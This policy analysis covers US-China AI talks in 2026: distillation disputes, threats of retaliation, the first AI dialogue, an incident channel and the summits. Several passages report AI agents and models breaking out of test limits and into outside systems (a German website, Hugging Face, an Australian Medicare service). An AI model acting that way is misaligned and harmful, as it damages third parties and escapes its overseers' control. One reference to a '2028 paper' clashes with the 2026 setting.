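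The ministry attached no preconditions to its offer, such as withdrawing the advisory or lifting US chip controls, though readers of Yuyuan Tantian's post might have expected some. But it proposed no subject, date or delegation, did not respond to the reported ideas on cyberattacks and self-policing, and did not say whether China would discuss distillation. Because the ministry considers distillation "a normal technical and commercial matter", Chinese negotiators could have argued that governments should not be involved. They could equally have welcomed a technical discussion of which uses are acceptable.

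### How the threat changed after July

In the next sentence of the statement, the ministry threatened that China "will resolutely take countermeasures" if Washington moves against Chinese AI companies "under the pretext of cracking down on distillation". Most foreign readers saw Xinhua's English wording, "resolute countermeasures".

China's Ministry of Commerce had said in July that China would take "all necessary measures" against any action causing "substantive harm to China's interests", according to the official English version of *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*. This was stock language; a spokesperson used nearly the same wording in a dispute over semiconductors, according to a May 2025 Xinhua report in The Star, *China urges U.S. to cease discriminatory measures*.

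The September wording is tougher. It includes *fanzhi* (countermeasures), which does not appear in the July text (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), and *bijiang*, which means that China will certainly act. "All necessary measures" could have included a lawsuit, a complaint to the World Trade Organization or a subsidy for Moonshot, whereas *fanzhi* implies retaliating against the United States.

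The September warning covers only action against Chinese AI companies in the name of stopping distillation, whereas the July warning covered any harmful act. A ban on American use of Chinese models on data security grounds, for example, could fall under the July warning but not the September one. But the September threshold is lower. The ministry dropped the requirement of substantive harm, so a symbolic sanction on a company with no American business might now be enough. The word "pretext" also leaves Beijing to judge Washington's motives.

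However, the threat applies only if the United States *carries out* acts of suppression. The ministry made it in reply to an advisory, so it evidently did not regard the advisory as such an act. A bill in Congress would probably not count until it became law and officials applied it. It is unclear whether the threat would cover American companies that followed the agencies' advice and fed poor answers to suspected distillers, since they would be private businesses acting on a government recommendation. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would clearly count.

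### What China could do in return

China's Ministry of Commerce had carried out a similar threat that summer. On 8 June the Pentagon added several Chinese firms to its list of alleged "Chinese military companies". In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Department of War's Inclusion*, the ministry protested that Washington was disregarding what the presidents had agreed in Beijing. On 22 June it banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to ten American entities. The same day, the Finance Ministry barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies.

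Asked about this at a press conference on 25 June, a spokesperson said that China had "no choice but to take countermeasures" (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026) and that all of the American companies were connected to the military. Beijing had responded to Washington's list with lists of its own, aimed at the same sector, while continuing to speak of a constructive relationship. If Washington blacklisted Moonshot, the obvious equivalent would be for Beijing to list American technology companies. Bloomberg's sources had said that sanctions and listings were among the options officials were preparing in August.

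Shutting Anthropic and OpenAI out of the Chinese market would do them almost no harm, because they do not sell their models there. To do more harm, Beijing would have to target businesses that depend on Chinese customers or supplies. It has done this before with its unreliable entity list, a blacklist of foreign companies it considers harmful to Chinese interests. In early 2025 it put Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, on the list and then barred it from exporting sequencers to China.

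China's most powerful tool was its control of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. China refines most of the world's supply. When it announced sweeping new export controls on them in October 2025, Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. The Commerce Ministry replied that it had notified Washington beforehand through the two countries' export control channel, and told the United States to correct its wrongdoing (Xinhua, *China's commerce ministry urges US to show sincerity for trade talks*, 2025). After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn, Beijing suspended the new controls for a year.

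Restricting rare earth exports could have hurt the American AI industry in a way that a ban on Claude could not, because data centres and chip factories rely on equipment that contains rare earths. But it would also have hurt manufacturers in Europe, Japan and elsewhere outside the dispute, and reopened the trade war two weeks before Xi was due in Washington. The June measures were a more likely model for a dispute over one start-up.

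## How outside observers read Beijing's position before the talks

By mid-September 2026 Beijing had offered talks and threatened retaliation but hadn't published an agenda, so outside analysts had to infer what it wanted, and they disagreed. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, believed that Chinese officials took the dangers of AI seriously but feared Washington would use safety talks to hold China back. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, believed Beijing saw the talks as a chance to win concessions. Analysts at the Asia Society, a New York institution with a research centre on China, described a bureaucracy so divided that the ministries speaking in public could not make commitments on behalf of the others.

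### Interest in safety and fear of containment

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argued that China no longer needed convincing about the risks but did need persuading that AI safety was not "another name for holding China back". As evidence of real concern, she cited the research group Concordia AI's finding that Chinese researchers' monthly output of frontier AI safety papers rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. These papers show what researchers care about, but they don't establish what officials want from a negotiation. Concordia also found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

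In September 2025, two bodies under China's internet regulator published a framework of AI risks that covers loss of human control and misuse in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has also built tests for extreme risks. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the lab's results similar to his company's.

Thorbecke cited Yuyuan Tantian's August post and, more persuasively, Xi's July speech in Shanghai as evidence that Beijing feared containment. In the speech, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase Chinese officials often use about American export controls.

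Some Chinese scholars wanted an exchange on safety but also feared it. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), from Concordia's newsletter, summarises an essay by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University. Cai proposed that the two countries share methods for testing models and reporting accidents, but wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that Washington alone had defined.

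McGuire's own proposals show why Beijing might worry. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), he wanted safety agreements that would put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and only "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He also wanted tighter chip controls. McGuire no longer worked for the government, but a Chinese official who read his proposals could reasonably see safety talks as a form of containment.

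### Whose models pose the risk

Imran Khalid thought Washington was worrying about the wrong country's models. His article for the website Foreign Policy In Focus, *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), began with the hijacked German website and the Hugging Face break-in, both carried out by OpenAI's agents without any Chinese involvement. He added that, according to TechCrunch, the National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos for offensive cyber operations. So when American officials warned about future Chinese models, they were comparing them with an American model that their own government planned to use for attacks.

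Khalid is right about these incidents, but they don't show that Chinese models are safer. The public learned of both only because Hugging Face and reporters revealed them, and Chinese companies may have had accidents that nobody reported. Nine days after Khalid's article, Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) listed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Google's Gemini among the models that had acted outside the intended limits of a safety test. Anthropic had also found that its models had compromised three organisations.

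Khalid raised an objection to his own argument. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group with suspected links to the Chinese state had used Claude to automate a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Khalid replied that the model was American and that its developer, not an export rule, had caught the spies. This is a fair point about enforcement, but the attackers were apparently Chinese, so each government could use the case to blame the other.

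The Associated Press described this mutual blame on 17 September in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), which ABC News ran. Trump was warning that regulation could let China overtake the United States, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted to slow China's progress while working with Beijing on safety. *Global Times* called Amodei's proposals a "Cold War playbook". Yet Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because they increasingly needed to cooperate.

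*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, offers a reason for Beijing to want that dialogue even if it got nothing else in return. It argues that the Communist Party cares most about staying in power and that a rogue AI causing chaos across China could threaten its rule. The party probably thinks it can manage Chinese laboratories, so it would worry more about an American company rushing out a new model under pressure from investors. The paper quotes no Chinese official saying this, but the theory explains why Beijing could distrust Washington and still want to know how American laboratories control their models.

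### Relief from export controls

According to Domino Theory, McGuire told Politico in May that China saw Washington's desire for talks as a chance to extract concessions that would help it close the gap in AI. The main precedent is the 2024 talks in Geneva, which Beijing used to protest against American restrictions.

Chen Xia, a columnist from Shandong whom Asia Times quoted in July, gave a similar account of Beijing's priorities, saying that China "truly cares about" access to technology and the easing of export controls. But Chen also said that China only wanted the dialogue to give it a fairer voice in global AI governance, which is a different aim. He has no known official role, so his remarks are weak evidence of what the government planned to ask for.

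Observers who doubt that Beijing wanted the talks to get it more American chips often cite its treatment of Nvidia's H200. In December 2025 the Trump administration cleared the chip for export to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Beijing then told customs officers not to admit it and told Chinese companies to hold their orders. Khalid concluded that China would not trade away its technological self-sufficiency.

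Khalid goes too far, though, in writing that the customer no longer needed the product. The companies had placed orders that could be put on hold, so they evidently still wanted the chips. The H200 also wasn't Nvidia's best chip, and Domino Theory notes that Washington had not agreed to relax its controls on newer designs. More importantly, the American restrictions cover the machines that make advanced chips. A government pursuing self-sufficiency could refuse finished chips and still badly want those machines. The H200 episode makes it less likely that Beijing would offer much for older chips, but it doesn't show that Beijing had lost interest in export controls.

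The makeup of China's delegation to the 2024 Geneva talks also fits poorly with McGuire's view. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment lists the Chinese bodies that took part, and the Commerce Ministry is not among them. Beijing complained about chip controls in Geneva without sending the ministry that would normally negotiate over them, so the complaint may have been more a protest than an attempt to win concessions.

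Beijing could also benefit from talks that brought no concessions. ChinaTalk describes a hawkish argument that long negotiations suit China because they delay changes to the status quo, and adds that both governments might want to look responsible while doing nothing. On that view, Beijing's friendly but empty statements in July were deliberate.

### The argument over trading chips for safety

Singer opposed any deal that eased US chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. He wanted Washington to reject such a "chips for safety" deal in 2026, as it had in 2024, and to limit the talks to extreme risks that neither government could contain alone.

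*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of why Beijing's motives matter. Developers don't yet know how to keep more powerful models safe, so progress depends on people who want to solve the problem and keep working on it. A government that tested its models only to obtain chips would do the work half-heartedly. Sheehan wrote that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials wanted only a bargain.

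Sheehan proposed "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own models safer out of self-interest, and the two would exchange warnings and testing methods where that helped both. Some of those methods might also help a rival build a stronger model, so his rule of thumb is to share a technique if it would make a model, say, 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

Thorbecke wanted the talks to give each government enough information about the other's safety work to prevent a race. Without that information, each could use suspicion as an excuse to speed up. She too concluded that the talks should be kept separate from bargaining over tariffs or chips, which she thought would get in the way. MacCarthy and Schonander applied this principle to Washington as well, warning against using safety talks to press China to restrict its open-weight models, because Beijing would see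 this as a backdoor attempt to limit its competitiveness.

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wire China that Washington should consider loosening its controls in exchange for a safety pact. He called the controls "an act of aggression" and said they had not stopped China from building powerful AI, so Washington would lose little by compromising on them. Paul Triolo thought tightening the controls would make technical talks harder, but he did not go as far as Mallaby. McGuire wanted tighter controls but thought the dialogue should leave them out.

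The case against a trade is stronger, mainly because China's side of it would be much harder to verify. China could count the chips it received, and Washington could not take them back, but the Americans would have to find out whether a Chinese laboratory had tested its models properly and was still doing so a year later. Mallaby's argument for a trade also counts against it, because if the controls make little difference, Beijing has no reason to concede much to have them removed.

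But keeping the subjects apart suits Washington, which already has its controls in place and would give up nothing. The administration was also not keeping them apart very carefully. Bessent, who led the trade negotiations with China, would also lead the AI talks, and the Americans reportedly planned to raise distillation, which is largely a commercial dispute. Beijing could reasonably ask why the talks would cover that complaint but not its own.

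### A government that had not settled its aims

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) gives reasons to doubt Thorbecke's and McGuire's assumption that Beijing has one purpose. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who can test advanced models lack the power to give orders. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct other agencies. The Commerce Ministry is stronger, but the state planning commission can overrule it in sensitive cases. Neither can speak for the internet regulator, the security services or the army.

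According to Sheehan, after ChatGPT appeared, Chinese leaders assigned the planning commission to coordinate AI policy across the government. They never announced this, and he could not tell how well it worked.

Beijing's conduct over the summer fits this account. Beijing was slow to decide whom to send and published no agenda. The Foreign Ministry answered questions about summits, and the Commerce Ministry responded to threats of sanctions.

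Another explanation for the silence is that Beijing had chosen its aims and was waiting for Washington to reveal its position first. The American side was hardly better organised. The Asia Society analysts found that no single American agency was in charge of evaluating frontier models, and the White House had denied that a mid-September meeting was planned. It would have been sensible for Beijing to avoid committing itself early.

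Divided authority within the Chinese government explains more of the record than a single hidden motive does. The internet regulator's worry about models escaping human control and the Commerce Ministry's worry about sanctions on Moonshot can both be sincere.

### What would tell these explanations apart

The text of any agreement was unlikely to show which reading of Beijing's position was right, because almost everyone expected it to be weak. A vague statement could result whether Beijing was cautious, had failed to get concessions or had not made up its mind. Triolo said a first meeting was "unlikely to solve any major problems", the Washington Examiner reported. Chen predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and blamed Washington, which he thought wanted a political success before the November midterm elections. Welch thought expectations should be low but not zero.

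The Chinese delegation would be more informative, especially the officials below its leader. Sheehan considered He Lifeng the natural choice to lead it simply because he was Bessent's usual counterpart, so his selection would reveal little about China's aims. Including experts from the internet regulator's standards bodies would suggest an interest in testing models. The Asia Society analysts were watching for Zeng Yi, a respected safety researcher who runs a government-backed institute in Beijing. If the foreign ministry sent its arms control department, which coordinates its work on AI, instead of the North America department that led in Geneva, that would also suggest an interest in safety. A delegation of mostly trade officials would support McGuire's view.

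A separate meeting on AI would suggest that both governments wanted to protect the subject from their other disputes. Including AI in the trade negotiations would make bargaining easier, but it would be poor evidence of Beijing's own motives, since Washington had already put its chief trade negotiator in charge of the AI talks.

Chinese statements about chip controls needed the most careful interpretation. China had complained about the controls for years, so another complaint would not favor either McGuire's view or Thorbecke's. McGuire's would gain much more support if Chinese officials refused to discuss testing or accidents until Washington eased the controls, while Thorbecke's would be more plausible if they discussed those subjects anyway.

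The Center for American Progress suggested a more direct test, in which the Americans would open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. Sheehan thought that such conversations often show whether officials have thought seriously about a risk. Outsiders would probably never hear the questions, but they could see whether Beijing named an agency to continue the work. A government still divided internally would find it harder to choose a ministry to take charge than to agree to another meeting.

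## What the talks produced, and what became of the conditions and threats

The first AI dialogue took place in New York on Sunday 20 September 2026, as part of a day of trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Scott Bessent led the American one. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also took part. They met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The White House had earlier denied planning such a meeting, but by 16 September Bessent was discussing the talks openly. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Washington was willing to discuss "shared risks" that weekend.

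### The first AI dialogue in New York

China's account of the meeting was very short. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has AI in its headline but is about trade until its last line, which adds that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, writes for AP that Bessent told reporters the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent also said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". Neither account mentions whether the teams discussed distillation, which Washington had reportedly planned to raise.

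On Thursday 24 September, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong confirmed that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Calling it the first cleared up a small uncertainty from May, because it meant that Beijing was not counting Geneva. In summarizing the consultations, he listed AI after tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an arrangement from earlier talks in Kuala Lumpur.

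The public accounts name three participants, all responsible for trade. Neither government appears to have published a list of the officials who handled AI, which might have shown whether Beijing brought technical experts. Beijing chose He Lifeng over the more senior Ding Xuexiang.

### The September summit

Xi's state visit ran from Wednesday 23 to Friday 25 September. On Thursday morning Trump announced in a post that AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence", would feature prominently in the talks, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said China's position was the same, and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. A few hours later Xi stood next to him at the White House and said that the two countries should ensure that AI's development "is always under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI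 guardrails*, pointed out that the administration's public position and its private diplomacy did not quite match. Xi's remark repeated the principle from his July speech in Shanghai. It did not support Trump's description of the Chinese position, since keeping a technology under control usually requires some action.

During the talks, Xi said the right approach was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). He also said the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) presents this as the main point of China's summary. In May, Bessent had said the purpose of the talks was to prevent misuse, but Chinese officials did not mention it then. By September Xi had adopted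 this purpose in general terms, without saying whose misuse he meant.

Both governments then published short passages on AI, the White House in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on Friday and China on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages, which are almost the same. Both list a dialogue on "risks and benefits", a communication channel for incidents, and another exchange in the autumn. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same three items as the consensus of the visit.

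The American and Chinese texts differ in small ways. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American version. The White House also called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that the leaders had agreed to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Asked about this, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected "their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The ministry politely avoided adopting the term and continued to use "AI", but did not dispute the White House's account of the agreement.

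The parallel Chinese wording suggests that the dialogue probably included AI models already on sale. The American text alone could suggest that it covered only future systems, because "superintelligence" normally means a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human.

The summit produced a text that Chinese ministries could cite when they referred to the leaders' consensus on AI. In July, when Lin Jian spoke of the presidents' common understandings on AI, neither government had published any. The summit also went further than Geneva, which had produced no agreement. CNN judged that the summit had "produced little substance", since both the dialogue and the channel had been under discussion beforehand, and that is partly fair. Beijing was pleased enough to call dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI the following Monday, according to Anadolu Agency's *China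 says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### The incident channel

The channel is the most practical result. It resembles Xiao Qian's August suggestion of a named emergency contact on each side, and Bessent presented it as an American proposal. As Bessent described it, either government could quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. For instance, if an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Washington could tell Beijing it was an accident before Beijing concluded it was an attack.

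For the channel to work, somebody has to notice an incident, decide that it is serious enough to report, and know whom to call. The person at the other end has to believe the message and know what to do. By mid-November, the two governments had published almost nothing about how this would happen. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* comparing the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. LaRoche argued that the two countries still lacked shared criteria for giving notice, so one might mistake a technical fault for an attack.

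An incident that OpenAI disclosed shows how hard the threshold would be to set. During internal training and evaluation in June, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Washington could have had reason not to tell Beijing, since the system was Australian and the harm was apparently slight, but the same model might have got into a Chinese system next.

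Open-weight models raise another difficulty, since Bessent spoke of each side reporting on its own models. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack a hospital, the developer may never know, and Beijing may have nothing to report. A government also has reasons to keep quiet about an accident it knows of, because a warning reveals what the model can do and could give the other side evidence to use in the next dispute. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but that distrust could delay even those.

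### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but he did not explain the term.

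Bessent described a firmer outcome, as he had in May. On 20 November he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, also quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". It relies only on the interview and cites no Chinese confirmation.

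His two versions differ in scope. The first covers every military decision that involves AI, down to a drone choosing a target, while the second covers only major actions, so it might allow a small autonomous strike. "Involved" is also vague, because it could describe a commander who approves each target or an officer who switches on a system in the morning and leaves it to choose targets all day. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out a week later, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

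Xi may well have said something of the kind. In Lima in 2024 he had accepted human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and since July he had been applying the principle to AI in general. A promise about military decisions would fall between the two in scope. But at the White House in September, Xi publicly stated only the general principle, which one side could easily hear as a specific promise. Bessent had also announced a protocol on malicious actors in May that never appeared in either government's written results. Until Beijing confirms the military agreement in its own words, it is safest to treat the claim as an American account of a conversation.

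### Did the November round take place?

Both governments had promised a round of the AI dialogue for November, separate from the presidents' meeting. Bessent had said he wanted that round to cover checks on advanced systems before release, human authority over consequential decisions, and the incident channel. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary listed none of these subjects. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date for the round.

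A week later there was still no sign of one. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, appeared on 24 November with a caption that still described the next dialogue as due that month. Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which was close to the first item on Bessent's list. On 23 November, Brookings held an online discussion titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (Brookings, 2026).

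There is no known public report of a November round. Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may have treated their conversations in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. They had done something similar in September, when Xinhua gave the first AI dialogue one line and the Commerce Ministry took four days to call it a dialogue. But either government would have had good reason to mention a separate session on testing, especially Washington, where Bessent was looking for achievements to list, so a postponement is at least as likely. The next fixed date was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time that year.

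### Technical talks in a trade negotiation

A source had told Reuters in July that Beijing wanted technical engagement, not political talks, and in September the Commerce Ministry had offered "professional" discussions. The session does not look like what they described, since trade negotiators led it and AI came up between tariff cuts and investment councils. None of the three people named in the public accounts would be expected to explain how to test a model for hacking ability. AI also got very little time, because the delegations had one Sunday for a long list of business.

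Beijing shares the blame for this with Washington. The Commerce Ministry, which handles trade disputes, made the offer, and its spokesperson said that China would stay in touch about follow-up work through the same trade mechanism. Beijing also had its own trade issues to raise. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests that week. Chinese officials had complained since July about Americans politicising trade and technology, but under this arrangement the same people on each side handled both subjects, which made it easier for either government to use one as leverage in bargaining over the other.

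Still, the trade channel had some advantages, because it already had regular meetings and senior officials who could reach their presidents. Bessent announced the notification proposal on a Sunday, and both leaders had approved a channel by the end of that week. The Geneva talks, which were separate from trade, produced nothing comparable. Trade talks may be a reasonable place to approve a hotline, but they may be a poor place to decide when it should be used.

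Two days after the Commerce Ministry described the AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations, the summit texts gave it a separate name and schedule. That would have allowed the governments to move it to a more technical setting. But neither passage assigns it to a ministry, and the missing November round would have been the first real chance to find out who was in charge.

### The August conditions

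In a post at the end of August, Yuyuan Tantian set out terms that Washington should first show that its rules bound American companies, and that the two countries should jointly draw the line between real threats and competition. Beijing did not wait for these terms to be met, and He Lifeng was in New York three weeks after the post, a day after the same account had attacked Anthropic again.

Washington did not meet the first of these terms at the summit. On the day Trump received Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The published AI passages contain no commitments on audits or disclosure for either American or Chinese companies. The demand would have been difficult to meet in any case, because the administration opposed new rules for its own industry and had few rules to show.

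The two governments moved slightly closer to the jointly drawn line the post asked for. If the incident channel is ever to work, they will have to agree on what counts as an incident, and that definition would be a small line of this kind. Bessent also wanted to discuss checks before release, which would require both countries to decide what the checks are for. But by late November these were only subjects for discussion, and the governments had not agreed on any definition.

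Judging by Bessent's CNBC interview, Washington was far from separating threats from competition. He said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which was exactly the distinction Yuyuan Tantian wanted. But he abandoned it on other subjects, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. His reasoning is similar to Anthropic's in its 2028 paper.

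Chinese officials kept up the general complaint in gentler language, as in Xi's line about not guarding against each other. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao Ning whether a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the coming summit. She replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw lines by ideology or form "closed and exclusive small circles", according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). She added that the two sides were in touch about the leaders' meeting, but did not say that the agreement would affect it. Four days earlier she had repeated that China was ready to carry out the leaders' consensus and build a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", as *National Business Daily* reported, citing Xinhua.

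Pakistan, a founding member of Beijing's new AI organisation, also made this complaint. Roytburg reported that it told the UN Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Other developing countries could support the August argument in this form.

None of these remarks repeats the demand for third-party audits or for proof that American rules bind American companies. Officials seem to have kept the grievance behind these terms without adopting the terms themselves. That fits the status of the account that published the terms, since a ministry that had set them would have had to explain why it attended the talks anyway.

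### The threats

The clearest American restriction that autumn came on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. Reuters did not describe the measure as a response to distillation.

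A limit on remote access covers the kind of arrangement Michael Kratsios alleged in July, when he said Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia systems in Thailand. It applies to every Chinese developer, so Washington would not have to prove anything about a particular company. It also gives those developers another reason to distil other companies' models.

The loss of rented computing power could well fall under the Commerce Ministry's July warning against substantive harm to Chinese interests. The September promise of countermeasures covered only action taken in the name of fighting distillation, so it would be harder to apply to a chip rule. Beijing went ahead with Xi's meeting with Trump that week despite the rule.

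The summit also gave Xi no visible relief from the controls. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, after Trump took a "very firm line", and that Chinese customers had ordered few. If Beijing entered the AI talks mainly to win better chips, it had gained little from them by late November.

In July, Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for industrial-scale distillation. The September passages on AI do not mention distillation, and in Reuters' account of the CNBC interview he spoke about chips and cyberattacks instead. These sources do not show whether Washington separately penalised Moonshot or any other company in the joint advisory, or whether Beijing retaliated, because either government would announce such a step in a separate notice.

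Both governments had reasons to be careful. Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter had grown from less than 15 percent to more than 54 percent in a year, CNN reported in September, and American companies such as Airbnb and Shopify were among the users of Chinese models. Sanctions on a popular Chinese developer could therefore also hurt American businesses. For Beijing, retaliation would have put at risk tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of imports on each side. After Shenzhen, the presidents still had to settle those cuts and the future of the tariff truce in Miami.
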